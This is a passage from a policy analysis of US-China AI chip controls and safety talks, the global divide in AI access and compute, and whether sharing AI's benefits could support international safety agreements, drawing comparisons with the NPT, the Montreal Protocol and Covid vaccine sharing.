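China began investing in domestic chips years before the controls, but the controls have given its chipmakers customers who might otherwise have chosen Nvidia. Outsiders could still see a domestic supply, since chip factories are large and few companies can run them, but it would be much harder to monitor without Beijing's consent. The longer the two governments wait, the more any agreement will depend on access to Chinese factories.

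### Whether controls have stopped safety talks

So far the controls and the talks have advanced together. The Biden administration tightened its chip rules in October 2023, and a month later Xi agreed to official talks on AI. China sent a delegation to the Geneva meeting in May 2024, though its account of the meeting includes a complaint about American restrictions. In November 2026 Xi received Trump three days after the Commerce Department announced its rule. When Beijing has suspended security talks in recent years, it has usually done so over Taiwan. In July 2024, for example, it halted nuclear arms control talks because of American weapons sales to the island.

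But attending a meeting commits a government to little. The suspicion may matter more once Washington asks for a limit on training or for inspectors in data centres. The law firm Squire Patton Boggs describes the December 2024 controls as aimed at delaying China's development of advanced AI and impairing its domestic chip industry (*The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules*, 2024). A Chinese official who knows this has good reason to ask whether a proposed cap on training has the same purpose.

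Guo Shan of Hutong Research told CNA that the chance of talks on AI safety had probably shrunk since the Nvidia scandal. But she said this was because Beijing sees an internal fight in Washington and doesn't know whom to talk to. If she is right, clearer authority on the American side would improve the chance of talks even with every control still in place.

### What a trade would look like

Neither government is known to have publicly offered to exchange chips for safety commitments. A trade would have to match concessions that differ in size and in how easily either side can take them back:

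| Washington could offer | Beijing could offer in return | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Rented computing power abroad | Outside safety tests of the models trained there | The Chinese company's secrets would sit on foreign machines |
| Licences for H200s | A duty on buyers to test models for cyber and biological dangers before release | Beijing has already turned most of these chips away |
| Permission to service DUV machines | Records of the AI chips made with them | China would reveal its output to a rival |
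| Blackwell chips | A verified limit on the largest training runs | The chips would help China most if it broke the limit |

Chips are hard to trade for promises because nobody can take the chips back after delivery. If the United States delivered 750,000 H200s, the most that its licences allowed, China would gain more than nine times Horinger's computing power and could drop its safety tests the next day. The United States could reduce this risk by delivering the chips in small batches, each on the condition that China had kept its promises since the last. China would also face a risk, since a later American president could stop the deliveries after Chinese companies had built their plans around them.

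Rented computing power avoids much of this problem because the operator can switch it off. The November rule already provides for case-by-case licences, so American officials could approve a large rental on condition that the customer let outsiders test the resulting model. This would need no treaty or vote in Congress, and one company could try it first. A customer that broke the condition would lose access but keep any model it had already downloaded.

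The H200 licences were a missed chance to try something similar. Their reported conditions cover the supply of chips to Americans, military use and who has access, but none requires a buyer to test its AI models before release. Beijing might have blocked the chips anyway, but offering them with a testing requirement would have shown whether it objected more to that requirement or to depending on American chips.

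### Why the two governments keep the subjects apart

According to Stan, the US trade representative said after the May 2026 Beijing summit that chip controls had not come up. China's account of the Shenzhen meeting does not mention them either. Besides avoiding an argument, each government has other reasons to leave the subject out.

Washington justifies the controls to its allies as a matter of national security, but the 25% tariff on the H200 already makes it harder to claim that it won't trade security for money. The Netherlands would find losses at ASML even harder to accept if Trump could bargain the restrictions away. Members of Congress from both parties would probably attack him for giving China computing power in exchange for promises.

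Beijing says that the controls are an abuse and that Washington should lift them without conditions. If China made concessions to have them removed, it would be accepting that the United States had a right to impose them. Testing a dangerous model as part of such a deal would also look like a favour to Americans, when China has its own reasons to do it. And Beijing would be making companies depend on American chips again after spending years telling them to buy Chinese ones.

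Keeping chip controls separate from other AI talks protects the incident channel, which neither side needs to make concessions to get. But a limit on training would affect how much an advantage in chips matters, so China could hardly accept one without asking what would happen to the controls. The United States would, in turn, need to know what China would do with the chips before relaxing them.

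## Who has access to AI, and what would widen it?

The United States and China argue over how many advanced chips China may have, but most other countries have almost none, and in the poorest ones most people are still offline. The AI divide consists of several gaps. A free model is useless in a village without electricity, and a hospital with fast internet may find no model that works in its patients' language. The way to widen access depends on which gap a country faces first.

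### Electricity and the internet

The World Bank and four partner agencies estimated that about 666 million people had no electricity in 2023, some 85% of them in sub-Saharan Africa. The agencies counted anyone with a basic connection as having power, so the number without a reliable supply is much higher.

The ITU (2026) estimates that 2 billion people are offline in 2026. Its first estimate for 2025 was the often-quoted 2.2 billion, but it has since lowered that to 2.1 billion, so the number offline fell by about 100 million in a year. In high-income countries 93% of people use the internet, compared with 32% in low-income countries. Even if every internet user in low-income countries used AI, only about a third of people there would be using it.

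Lack of network coverage explains little of the gap in access to AI. About 97% of the world's population lives within reach of at least a 3G network, which is enough for typing questions to a chatbot. Owning a phone and being able to afford data matter more. Only 57% of people aged ten and over in low-income countries own a mobile phone. In the least developed countries, a UN category of especially poor states, the median price of a mobile data plan is 6.1% of average income, three times the usual affordability target of 2%. 5G reaches 86% of people in high-income countries but only 4% in low-income ones, so AI services that depend on live video will spread more slowly in low-income countries.

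### Who uses AI

The most widely quoted estimates of AI use across countries come from Microsoft, which sells AI. The figures below are from its *AI Diffusion Report 2025 H2* (2026) and *AI Diffusion Report 2026 Q1* (2026) and, for the second quarter, from Infobae's *El 18,8 % de la población en edad de trabajar* (2026). The figures give the share of people aged 15 to 64 who used a generative AI product during each period.

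| Period | Global North | Global South | Gap in points | North divided by South |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2025 | 22.9% | 13.1% | 9.8 | 1.75 |
| Second half of 2025 | 24.7% | 14.1% | 10.6 | 1.75 |
| First quarter of 2026 | 27.5% | 15.4% | 12.1 | 1.79 |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 28.8% | 16.2% | 12.6 | 1.78 |

Microsoft describes the divide as widening and says that use grew nearly twice as fast in the North as in the South in the second half of 2025. That is true in percentage points (1.8 against 1.0), but relative to its starting level, use grew by about 8% in both groups. The ratio in the last column has barely changed, so the South is growing at about the same rate from a lower base and is not catching up.

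Microsoft's method has weaknesses. *Measuring AI Diffusion* (Misra, Wang and colleagues, 2025) explains that Microsoft starts with anonymous usage data from its own products in 147 economies and adjusts them for how many people have computers and phones. Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age adults who use generative AI* (2026) warns that coverage is limited in Russia, Iran and parts of China. Microsoft also leaves out some newer AI services, and it expects a wider count in its next report to raise China's rate in particular, according to ETN's *Suomi jää tekoälyn käytössä Pohjoismaiden hännille*. Microsoft's averages for the North, the South and the world are consistent only if about a fifth of working-age people live in the North, which is too few to include China. A higher Chinese rate would therefore raise the South's average and shrink the reported gap without anyone else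 gaining access.

According to Key4biz's *L'Italia al 26° posto per l'uso dell'AI generativa secondo Microsoft*, a single use is enough to count someone as a user. The article also compares two estimates for Italy in 2025. Microsoft estimated that 27.8% of working-age people used generative AI, while the Politecnico di Milano estimated that about two in three internet users had tried a tool such as ChatGPT. The two groups differ, but not enough to explain the gap, so neither figure is very reliable as an exact level of use. Microsoft's figures are more reliable for the trend over time.

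### Language, skills and money

People in countries such as Malawi and Laos, where the main languages have little text online, use AI less than their income and internet access would predict, according to Microsoft's *AI Diffusion Report*. Language also affects the price of using AI. A model splits text into short pieces called tokens, and companies usually charge developers by the token. Text in a language that was rare in the training data can break into several times as many tokens as the same text in English, so the same question costs more and takes longer to answer.

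Making AI models better at local languages seems to help. South Korea, Thailand and Japan made the largest gains in AI use in early 2026, and Microsoft partly credits the models' improved performance in Asian languages. But South Korea's government had also paid to bring AI into schools, workplaces and public services, and AI use in the country rose by almost 15 points in a year. Nobody has separated the two effects. South Korea is also rich and almost entirely online, so a similar campaign would reach far fewer people in Malawi.

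Skilled people are also concentrated in a few countries. MacroPolo, an American think tank, tracked researchers with papers at a leading AI conference in 2022 and found that about 70% of the top group worked in the United States or China. This figure leaves out the engineers who install and adapt existing models, whom most countries need more than researchers. Many developing countries also lack a plan for training these engineers. The UN's scientific panel found that fewer than a third have adopted a national AI strategy, according to Media Rights Agenda's *UN Scientific Panel Warns AI Benefits Will Depend on Governance*.

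Private investment is even more uneven. UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body, reported that the United States received about 70% of the world's private AI investment in 2023. Among developing countries, only China, with $7.8 billion, and India, with $1.4 billion, received significant amounts. These totals come from databases of announced deals, so they miss many small local firms.

### Where the chips are

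In *AI Compute Sovereignty*, Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu (2025) ask how much computing power is on a country's territory, who owns the data centres, and who supplies the chips. They looked at nine large cloud companies (firms that rent out computing over the internet) from the United States, China and Europe, which together hold about 70% of the world market. The companies' websites list the chips customers can rent and where.

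Nine companies had 225 clusters of data centres, of which 132 offered AI chips, according to ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty*. Those 132 were in 33 countries, only 24 of which had chips suitable for training models. Of those 24, Brazil was the only country in South America and South Africa the only one in Africa.

American companies ran 87 of the AI clusters covered in The Decoder's *African and South American countries are almost entirely excluded*, Chinese companies ran 39 and European companies ran six. Only 26 of the clusters were in the United States and 22 in China, so American companies must have had at least 61 abroad and Chinese companies at least 17. Brazil and South Africa have clusters within their borders, but all nine companies running them are foreign. Nearly every country also depends on foreign chips, since most of the chips were Nvidia's.

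The method shows whether a cluster has AI chips, but not how many. One with a few hundred chips counts the same as one with 100,000, as OECD's *The geography of AI compute* acknowledges. The method also leaves out government machines and local cloud companies. Countries other than the United States and China have about 10% of the computing power in leading AI supercomputers, according to the UN panel's figures reported in The Next Web's *UN's first global AI science panel* (2026).

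A country can use AI without having chips on its soil, because signals quickly reach data centres abroad. Light in a fibre-optic cable would travel the 12,000 km from Washington to Nairobi and back in about 0.12 seconds, much less time than a chatbot takes to write its answer. Local chips matter more for hospitals and ministries whose data may not leave the country, and for governments that want legal control over the machines.

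A modest site hosting 1,000 chips would use about 12 million kilowatt-hours of electricity a year, at the 1.4 kilowatts per chip used earlier. That equals the yearly use of some 68,000 people in sub-Saharan Africa outside South Africa, at the commonly quoted average of 180 kilowatt-hours each.

### What AI costs someone on a low income

In the year to June 2026, the World Bank classed a country as low-income if its national income was no more than $1,135 per person, or about $95 a month. A $20 monthly subscription to a leading chatbot would cost 21% of that, compared with about 0.3% of national income per person in the United States. Most people earn less than the average, so for most people the subscription would take a larger share of income than these figures show.

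An open-weight model is free to download, but someone has to pay for the machine that runs it. If a chip like Nvidia's H100 rents for $2.50 an hour, it costs $1,825 a month. One such chip can run a mid-sized model for perhaps 1,000 light users. Kimi K3 is far bigger, with 2.8 trillion parameters. Stored compactly, at half a byte each, they fill 1.4 terabytes, and an H100 holds 0.08 terabytes. The model would need 18 chips to fit in memory, and in practice three servers with eight chips each.

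| Way of using AI | Monthly cost per person | Share of a $95 income |
|---|---|---|
| Subscription to a leading chatbot | $20 | 21% |
| Small open model on a $360 laptop that lasts three years | $10 | 11% |
| Mid-sized open model on one chip, 100 users | $18.25 | 19% |
| Mid-sized open model on one chip, 1,000 users | $1.83 | 2% |
| Kimi K3 on 24 chips, 1,000 users | $43.80 | 46% |

These figures exclude the cost of internet access, and the open models would also need someone to maintain them. Most of the savings come from sharing a model among many users. A university or health service could offer a mid-sized model for a tenth of the subscription price, while a small clinic on its own would save almost nothing. The laptop is expensive for what its model can do, but it keeps working during internet outages.

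Companies also sell cheaper plans and give away basic versions. In 2025, OpenAI introduced a plan in India for 399 rupees a month, about $4.50, and then offered it free for a year. Free services are the cheapest form of access for people who ask a few questions a day, but they last only as long as companies find them worthwhile.

### What the United States offers

In July 2025 Trump ordered a programme to export complete AI systems. Groups of companies propose packages that combine chips, data centre equipment, models, security and applications for fields such as health and farming. If the Commerce Department selects a package, the companies get diplomatic support and can seek government loans and guarantees. They must still obey export controls.

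The order sets no budget and reserves nothing for poor countries. It came three weeks after Washington closed its aid agency, USAID, and it promotes sales instead of aid. A government that buys a package gets parts that work together, but it would have trouble replacing any single part because the suppliers at every layer are American.

American cloud companies have delivered far more than the programme has promised, mostly to countries that can pay. They also sell versions of their services designed to give governments more control. Stanford HAI's *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings* finds that these can increase local control over data, machines and models, but often shift a country's dependence rather than end it. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*, a review of 775 data centre projects outside the United States, estimates that American companies operate 48% of them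 when weighted by investment. Those companies may be subject to American law even when the data centre is in another country.

Foreign rules can quickly cut a customer off from services it relies on. In July 2025 Microsoft suspended services to Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner part-owned by Russia's Rosneft, after the European Union imposed sanctions on it. Nayara lost access to its email and its own data for about a week, and went to court before Microsoft restored the services.

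On 20 November 2026 Trump said he would not allow American companies to build data centres in other countries, then said that they could, but would pay "a tremendous tax", according to WFTV's *Trump seeks to penalize US companies that build AI data centers abroad*. He had not yet told his staff. The Vanguard USA's *Trump Says U.S. Firms Can't Build Data Centers Overseas* (2026) quotes his reason, that "China will take all of them", and notes that only Congress can impose taxes. The Commerce Department had restricted Chinese companies' remote use of such data centres four days earlier, so a general ban would do little more to restrict China.

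Trump's threat to ban US firms from building data centres overseas is not yet policy. IBTimes UK's *Donald Trump Wants To Ban Us Firms From Building Overseas Data Centres* (2026) reports that he gave no tax rate, timetable or means of enforcement. But a ban would conflict with his own export programme, which needs machines in the buyer's country if the buyer wants control of them. A student in Nairobi could still use ChatGPT from servers in Virginia, but a hospital that must keep its records in Kenya would have to look for a local, European or Chinese supplier. Washington would also lose a way to influence how people use exported chips, which it has through American operators.

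### What China offers

China's most useful contribution to access so far has come from its companies rather than a state aid programme. Anyone can download models from DeepSeek, Alibaba or Moonshot without joining WAICO or signing an agreement with the Chinese government. Users accept the licence and supply their own chips and engineers.

*China Plants The Flag*, from the newsletter aicentral, reports that the Chinese government pledged 5,000 places for AI training and research over five years at the Shanghai conference in July 2026. China also promised cooperation centres for regional groups such as the African Union and the Association of Southeast Asian Nations, and said it would bring its Mazu weather prediction system to 30 countries. If the training places were shared equally among the 134 members of the Group of 77, the main coalition of developing countries at the UN, each would get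 seven or eight a year. That could staff a small national AI office but would not train a workforce. The pledge runs until 2031, so it is too early to judge whether China will keep it.

China has a longer record of building infrastructure. Senegal opened a national data centre in 2021 with a Chinese loan and Huawei equipment, and its president told the government to move its data there from foreign servers. Subsidised loans from China's Export-Import Bank normally require the borrower to use a Chinese contractor and make at least half of the purchases from China. The centre in Senegal stores ordinary government data, but AI needs far more specialised chips.

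AI chips are the resource China can least spare. At the same conference, Huawei showed a cluster of 8,192 chips that it designed to work without American semiconductors. One such cluster would use about 4% of the 200,000 AI chips that an American official thought Huawei could make in 2025. Until Chinese production grows, each cluster Huawei sells abroad will leave fewer chips for Chinese developers.

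| Offer | Status in late 2026 | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|
| American export packages | Government programme since July 2025 | American suppliers throughout; export controls |
| American clouds | At least 61 AI clusters abroad in the Oxford count | Continuing payment; operators subject to American law |
| Chinese open-weight models | Available to download | Licence terms; the user provides chips and staff |
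| Chinese clouds and data centres | At least 17 AI clusters abroad in the Oxford count | Continuing payment; loans often tied to Chinese suppliers |
| Chinese training places | A pledge for five years from July 2026 | About 1,000 places a year |

### What countries build for themselves

*The Environmental Cost of Digital Sovereignty* (2026) divides sovereignty over AI into four parts: data, compute, models and rules. A country can control some of them and share or rent the rest. Brookings (2026) calls the practical version of this "managed interdependence", in which a country maps what it depends on at each layer, uses several suppliers and makes sure it can switch between them. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, adds that a country behind the frontier may gain more from adopting foreign AI quickly than from building its own.

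India has concentrated on compute. Its government approved the IndiaAI Mission in March 2024 with a budget of about $1.25 billion. The mission pays part of the bill when start-ups and researchers rent chips from approved private companies, instead of relying on one state supercomputer. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, classes this approach as a voucher scheme. By late 2025 the government reported about 38,000 chips in the programme, at an average price of 65 rupees an hour, or less than a dollar. At that price the single chip in the cost example would rent for about $550 a month instead of $1,825.

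India has more than a sixth of the world's people, but its 38,000 chips are about 0.2% of the 20.2 million that Epoch AI has counted worldwide. Still, DeepSeek trained the base of its R1 model on about 2,000 chips, so India has enough for several serious projects at once if the scheme doesn't divide them among too many projects. The scheme makes chips cheaper for Indians, but India still depends on foreign companies, which design nearly all of them.

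Researchers in Africa have started by collecting data. For the African Next Voices project, teams in Kenya, Nigeria and South Africa recorded about 9,000 hours of everyday speech in 18 languages, on subjects such as farming and health. The Gates Foundation contributed $2.2 million, which is tiny by the AI industry's standards. Speech matters particularly where many people can't read or have no keyboard in their own language. In 2025, the African company Cassava Technologies announced a plan to add computing power by installing about 12,000 Nvidia chips in five countries over three to four years. The recordings are more useful to developers today because they already exist, but African companies will eventually need both data and chips.

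In 2023 AI Singapore, a government-funded programme, began releasing SEA-LION, a series of models for Southeast Asian languages such as Indonesian, Thai and Vietnamese. By its own count, these languages made up 13% of the first version's training text, compared with 0.5% for Meta's Llama 2. The team trained its first small models from scratch. Later it saved money by adapting open-weight models from Meta and Google, and in November 2025 it released a version built on Alibaba's Qwen. People in neighbouring countries much poorer than Singapore can use the models for free.

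### Whether open-weight models bring independence

A ministry that downloads an open-weight model can keep it. The developer can't raise the price, close the account or read the ministry's questions, and local engineers can adapt the model to their own language. Even Microsoft, which sells access to closed models, says open-weight ones can lower barriers to access, according to Heute's *Österreich bei KI-Nutzung weltweit auf Platz 18*. If Nayara had run downloaded software on its own machines, sanctions could have stopped updates but not shut it out overnight.

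But the ministry still needs chips and newer models. In 2026, the best open models were about four months behind the best closed ones. If their developers stopped publishing, a country that relied on them would be 16 months behind a year later. Developers have reasons to stop, since giving away a model that was expensive to train makes sense mainly while a company is looking for customers. Alibaba already offers one of its strongest models only through its own paid service.

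A downloaded model also reflects its developer's choices. Chinese companies train their models to pass the political content tests required for public services in China, so a school in Lagos may get evasive answers about Tiananmen Square or Taiwan. Skilled users can change this, as the American company Perplexity did in early 2025 when it retrained DeepSeek's R1 to answer questions the original avoided. A school is unlikely to have the staff to do the same, or to notice subtler problems.

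So open weights make a country's dependence on foreign developers occasional rather than daily. This is a real gain for a country that can run the models itself, but a much smaller one for a country that must rent foreign machines to do so. AI Singapore's move from American models to a Chinese one suggests that occasional dependence is tolerable when a programme has its own regional text, its own tests and people who know how to use them. AI Singapore had all three, and they worked with whichever base model was best at the time. For a country with little money, these are a better first investment than a data centre, provided that its people have electricity and can afford to go online.

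## Does sharing the benefits help safety cooperation?

Better access to AI would help clinics and schools in poorer countries even if it made nobody safer. But the states and companies that would pay for it usually want something in return, and poorer countries could offer help with safety. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning et al., 2025) treats safety cooperation as one of several motives for sharing, alongside economic growth and technological independence for the recipients. Whether sharing makes this cooperation easier depends mostly on what countries share, because a grant for a testing agency affects the danger very differently from a copy of a frontier model's weights.

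### How access could support safety rules

Sharing benefits can help safety cooperation most directly through a bargain, in which a country gets access in return for accepting limits it would otherwise ignore. Suppose, hypothetically, that a country loses 3 units of benefit by obeying the rules and gains 4 from free models it can download whether or not it joins an agreement. If joining brings nothing extra, the country ends up with 1 inside the agreement and 4 outside, so it stays out. If members get access worth 8 in total, it ends up with 5 inside and joins. But if the free models improve until they are worth 6, it stays out again. Offering access can therefore bring a country into an agreement only if it can't easily get the same thing elsewhere.

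*International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) describes a proposal that would instead discourage countries from staying out. Countries with certified safety rules would restrict trade in AI products with countries that lacked certification.

Most countries cannot train a frontier model, so their promise not to train one would change little. They can, however, refuse to host developers who want to evade the rules. They could also let inspectors into data centres, stop the resale of chips and prosecute people who misuse models. In the Oxford count, large cloud companies had AI chips in only 33 countries, so a few dozen governments could cover most of the places where a developer could rent enough chips for a large training run. A rule against misusing open-weight models would need the support of far more governments.

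Governments are also more likely to enforce rules that they consider fair. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) gives one fairness argument for sharing: everyone bears some of the risk of AI development, so everyone should get some of the gains. Unlike the bargain, this argument applies to countries that have nothing to trade. Participation in AI governance is lopsided. Dennis and colleagues cite a UN study of seven international AI initiatives, in which only the G7 countries belonged to all seven and 118 countries belonged to none.

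### How access could make safety harder

Sharing could spread the abilities that safety rules are meant to contain. A model that helps a laboratory design medicines may also help someone design a weapon, and nobody can recall it once others have copies. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023) proposes a joint international laboratory. The laboratory would share benefits among its member states to win legitimacy, but it might have to choose researchers more selectively to prevent misuse.

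Sharing can also change how hard countries race. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, a credible promise that the winner would share its gains should lower *e*, the enmity between teams. With µ = 1 and *n* teams that don't know anyone's capability, their formula for the chance of disaster, 1 − µ/(*en*), gives these results:

- Two teams with full enmity (*e* = 1) face a 50% chance.
- If a promise to share profits halves the enmity, the chance falls to zero.
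- If the winner shares technology instead, and this brings three more teams into the race, the chance is 60% even with the lower enmity.

The numbers are made up, but the example shows why sharing money and sharing technology can have opposite effects. Dennis and colleagues cite research with a similar warning, that technology that narrows the gap could lead a country to join a race it would otherwise have avoided.

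The United States and China might also compete for partners by setting fewer conditions. In the invented bargain, a country would prefer a rival's offer of access worth 6 with no rules to membership worth 5. Wiaterek and Snoeij (2025) point out in *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing* that the rivalry between the two countries already influences how AI's benefits spread. According to Xiong, Xi told the Shanghai conference in July 2026 that the world should help the Global South build capacity and avoid "new historical injustice" in AI. Washington is promoting its own export packages. Neither country's offers are known to require recipients to test models for dangerous abilities, so there are few safety conditions to loosen so far.

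A crowded agenda could also delay urgent measures. The UN's Geneva Dialogue had two days to cover AI's opportunities, gaps in access and skills, safety, and human rights. Aneja and Gupta (2026), in *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, criticise the Dialogue for putting opportunities and access ahead of safety and rights, and for assuming that wider access to AI is always desirable. If governments have to settle everything together, a government can stall a safety rule it dislikes by demanding more money, or stall funding it doesn't want to provide by demanding stricter rules.

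The NYU Center on International Cooperation's *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance 2026* (2026) proposes a single roadmap for both risk and access, with annexes for governments to negotiate. This could reduce delays if governments may adopt an annex on testing frontier models before agreeing on one about finance.

### The nuclear bargain

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, is the best-known agreement that offers access to a technology in exchange for limits on its use. Countries without nuclear weapons promised never to acquire them and to accept inspections. In return, the treaty recognised their right to peaceful nuclear technology. The five countries that had tested a weapon before 1967 promised to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. Almost every state has joined, though India, Israel and Pakistan never did.

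In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, but only nine have them today. Access to civilian nuclear technology probably explains only part of why so few countries have them. West Germany and Japan, for example, also had American military protection, which an AI benefit-sharing scheme would not offer.

The main complaint about the treaty is that countries without nuclear weapons accepted a lasting ban on acquiring them, which inspectors verify, while the five nuclear powers made a disarmament promise with no deadline. Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) finds that those five still resist serious talks on disarmament.

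In May 2026 the treaty's review conference ended without agreement for the third time in a row. Jiji Press' *NPT Review Conference Ends without Final Document* (2026) attributes the failure to differences over disarmament, while Goodman's *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper* (2026) blames a deadlock over Iran. So the unequal bargain is one of several sources of trouble. Experts cited in Geo News' *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations* (2026) say the treaty remains in force but with less legitimacy.

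India's history shows how sharing can backfire. Its first nuclear test, in 1974, used plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. In 2008 the United States persuaded other suppliers to let India buy civilian nuclear technology even though it had never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty. India got this benefit without accepting the treaty's ban on weapons, which weakened other countries' incentive to comply.

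Nuclear suppliers also undercut each other. In the mid-1970s France agreed to sell South Korea and Pakistan plants that could extract plutonium, and West Germany made a similar deal with Brazil. The main suppliers responded to India's test and to these sales by agreeing on minimum conditions for exports, which they published in 1978. The United States and the Soviet Union both took part, despite the Cold War. Washington and Beijing could likewise agree not to supply large clusters of AI chips without basic checks on their use.

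An AI bargain would be harder to design than the nuclear one. The fissile form of uranium makes up no more than about 5% of the uranium in ordinary reactor fuel, compared with around 90% in a typical bomb, so a supplier can sell fuel that the buyer can't put straight into a weapon. But the same AI model can do both useful and dangerous work. A country can also download a capable model without joining any agreement, which isn't possible with a reactor.

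### The ozone fund

The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which restricts chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, linked benefits to safety more successfully. It gave developing countries that used little of these chemicals ten extra years to comply. China and India stayed out at first because they would have had to pay for new technology to solve a problem that richer countries had mostly caused.

In 1990 the treaty's members created a fund to cover developing countries' "agreed incremental costs", meaning the extra expense of complying. China joined the treaty in 1991 and India in 1992, and every UN member has since joined.

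The Montreal Protocol avoided much of the resentment that the NPT caused. Rich countries accepted limits on the same chemicals as developing countries and had to meet them sooner. Seven rich and seven developing countries sit on the executive committee of the protocol's fund, and a vote needs a majority of each group to pass. The protocol also restricted trade in the chemicals with countries that stayed out, much as the certification proposal would for AI products.

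Money did not guarantee compliance. In 1999 the fund agreed to pay China about $150 million to stop producing CFCs, but illegal production of one of them, CFC-11, later resumed there.

The ozone comparison fails mainly because ozone-depleting chemicals had substitutes. A refrigerator factory could switch to a different coolant and calculate the extra cost. No safe substitute can do everything a more capable AI model might do, and nobody could put an agreed price on the medicines or growth a country gave up by forgoing such a model. The cost of safety work is much easier to calculate, so an AI fund could pay for a testing agency, an incident-reporting office and inspectors' visits without trying to compensate countries for slower progress.

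### Covid-19 vaccines

Rich countries bought most of the early Covid-19 vaccines before the world had agreed on how to share them. In January 2021 the head of the World Health Organization (WHO) reported that at least 49 richer countries had administered more than 39 million doses, while one of the poorest had administered only 25 doses. COVAX, an international programme for sharing vaccines, aimed to deliver 2 billion doses in 2021 but delivered fewer than half. One reason was that India, whose factories COVAX relied on, held back exports as its own epidemic worsened. A promise of future access to AI could fail in the same way if a government facing a crisis kept scarce chips for its own citizens.

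Unfair treatment can also discourage countries from sharing warnings. In 2007 Indonesia stopped sending samples of a dangerous bird flu virus to WHO laboratories, because companies could use them to make vaccines that Indonesia could not afford. Governments took until 2011 to agree on rules that linked sharing samples to receiving some of the vaccines. In November 2021 South Africa promptly reported the Omicron variant of Covid-19, and many countries responded by banning travellers from southern Africa. A government deciding whether to report an AI incident will likewise want to know whether other countries will help it or punish it.

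Sharing AI differs from sharing vaccines in two ways. Many people can use the same AI model if there are enough chips to run it, whereas each vaccine dose can go to only one person. A capable model might also give its recipient new power to harm others, which a vaccine does not.

The closest parallel is help with cyber defence. An attack can spread from a poorly protected network to networks in other countries, so repairing that network protects those countries too. Attackers could also use a model that finds flaws, so sharing the repairs would often be safer than sharing the model.

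### What the UN consultation found

Before the Geneva Dialogue, the UN asked governments, companies, researchers and campaigners for their views on AI governance and received more than 1,500 written submissions. Governments were the only group to put capacity building first, while most other groups put safety first, according to IT-Online. More than 500 submissions asked for the process to continue after July.

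The form, which OECD (2026) reproduces in its submission, let respondents choose up to four of seven themes, so they could pick both safety and capacity building. Their choices therefore don't show that governments rejected safety or that other groups rejected capacity building. CCG and GNI (2026), an Indian research centre and an international digital rights network, asked for dedicated funds for capacity building.

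Respondents may also have meant different things by safety. The Global South Alliance's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026) asked governments to define "red lines" for AI uses that threaten human rights, democracy or the well-being of society. Bryson (2026), in *Full response to the April 2026 UN Consultation*, called for human control of AI and legal liability for it, but wanted "no nonsense" about AI itself being an existential threat. Counting both responses under safety would hide a large disagreement about which dangers matter.

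The respondents chose to take part, so they don't represent the public or even all governments. Some had obvious interests. For example, CCIA (2026), an association of technology companies, wanted industry to take part on an equal footing with governments. The submissions can show which arguments organised groups make and where those groups differ, but not what share of the world's people would put safety first. IT-Online also gives only the order of the priorities, so the gap between first and second could be tiny.

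More than half of the submissions came from Asia and Africa, and civil society sent more than any other group, according to Aneja and Gupta. This makes it less likely that only Western respondents cared about safety, though confirming that would require a breakdown by both region and type of respondent. Governments ranked capacity building first, which is not surprising, since developing countries make up about two-thirds of the UN's members. The ranking still matters to negotiators, because a safety agreement with nothing on capacity building would leave out these governments' top priority.

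### What countries could share

Dennis and colleagues divide benefit sharing into resources for building AI, access to finished systems, and a share of the money made from AI. The table separates the resources into compute and technology transfer. Its ratings are rough judgements based on their analysis, not scores they gave.

| Form of sharing | Example | Value to recipients | Risk of spreading dangerous capability |
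|---|---|---|---|
| Access to models | Narrow tools for health or farming | High where staff can use them | Low |
| Access to models | Frontier model on the developer's servers | High where people are online, but the developer can end it | Low to moderate |
| Access to models | Frontier model's weights | High for countries with chips and engineers | High if the model has dangerous skills |
| Compute | Rented computing power | Moderate to high for local developers | Moderate, since the provider can monitor and stop it |
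| Compute | Chips delivered to the country | High, but expensive to house and run | Low for a few hundred, high for tens of thousands |
| Technology transfer | Training for engineers | High but slow | Low |
| Technology transfer | Methods for training frontier models | Low without chips and data | High for a recipient that has both |
| Money | Grants or a share of AI profits | High, because recipients choose how to spend it | Low unless it buys a large cluster |

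A developer that keeps a model on its own servers can limit how customers modify it and block those who misuse it, but it could also use that control to cut off another country's ministry during a political dispute. Rented computing power involves a similar trade-off. Dennis and colleagues suggest that cloud companies could classify customers' work to check that nobody is training a high-risk model, but this would give the companies some knowledge of what foreign customers are doing.

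Compute and technical knowledge are also of little use to a country without people who can apply them, and those people often leave. Dennis and colleagues cite a report that only about a fifth of the AI researchers trained in India in 2022 stayed there. A training programme therefore works better if it comes with jobs or research grants at home.

Giving money is the most flexible way to share AI's benefits and the least likely to spread dangerous skills, but large sums are hard to secure. Under one proposal, the Windfall Clause, AI companies would promise now to give away part of any future profits above a very high threshold. OpenAI had a similar arrangement that capped investors' returns and reserved the excess for its nonprofit parent, but it dropped the cap when it restructured in 2025.

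Governments also have a poor record of sharing wealth. Only five of 31 wealthy donor countries exceeded the UN's foreign aid target in 2023. A country that accepts limits on AI should therefore want payment up front rather than a share of profits that may never arrive.

Existing funding is far too small for a global bargain. Between January 2020 and September 2023, the US Export-Import Bank approved nearly $8 million to help countries buy American AI technology, enough for about 270 H200 chips at $30,000 each.

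### Whether access should depend on safety commitments

Conditions on shared benefits would give countries a reason to follow safety rules and make it harder to misuse what they receive. The objection is that such conditions would repeat old inequalities, with rich countries deciding what poorer ones may do with technology. Dennis and colleagues describe two ways this could happen. A leading state could restrict exports, then offer to ease the restrictions in return for concessions and call that a benefit. It could also let a country come to rely on its AI for public services, then threaten to withdraw it.

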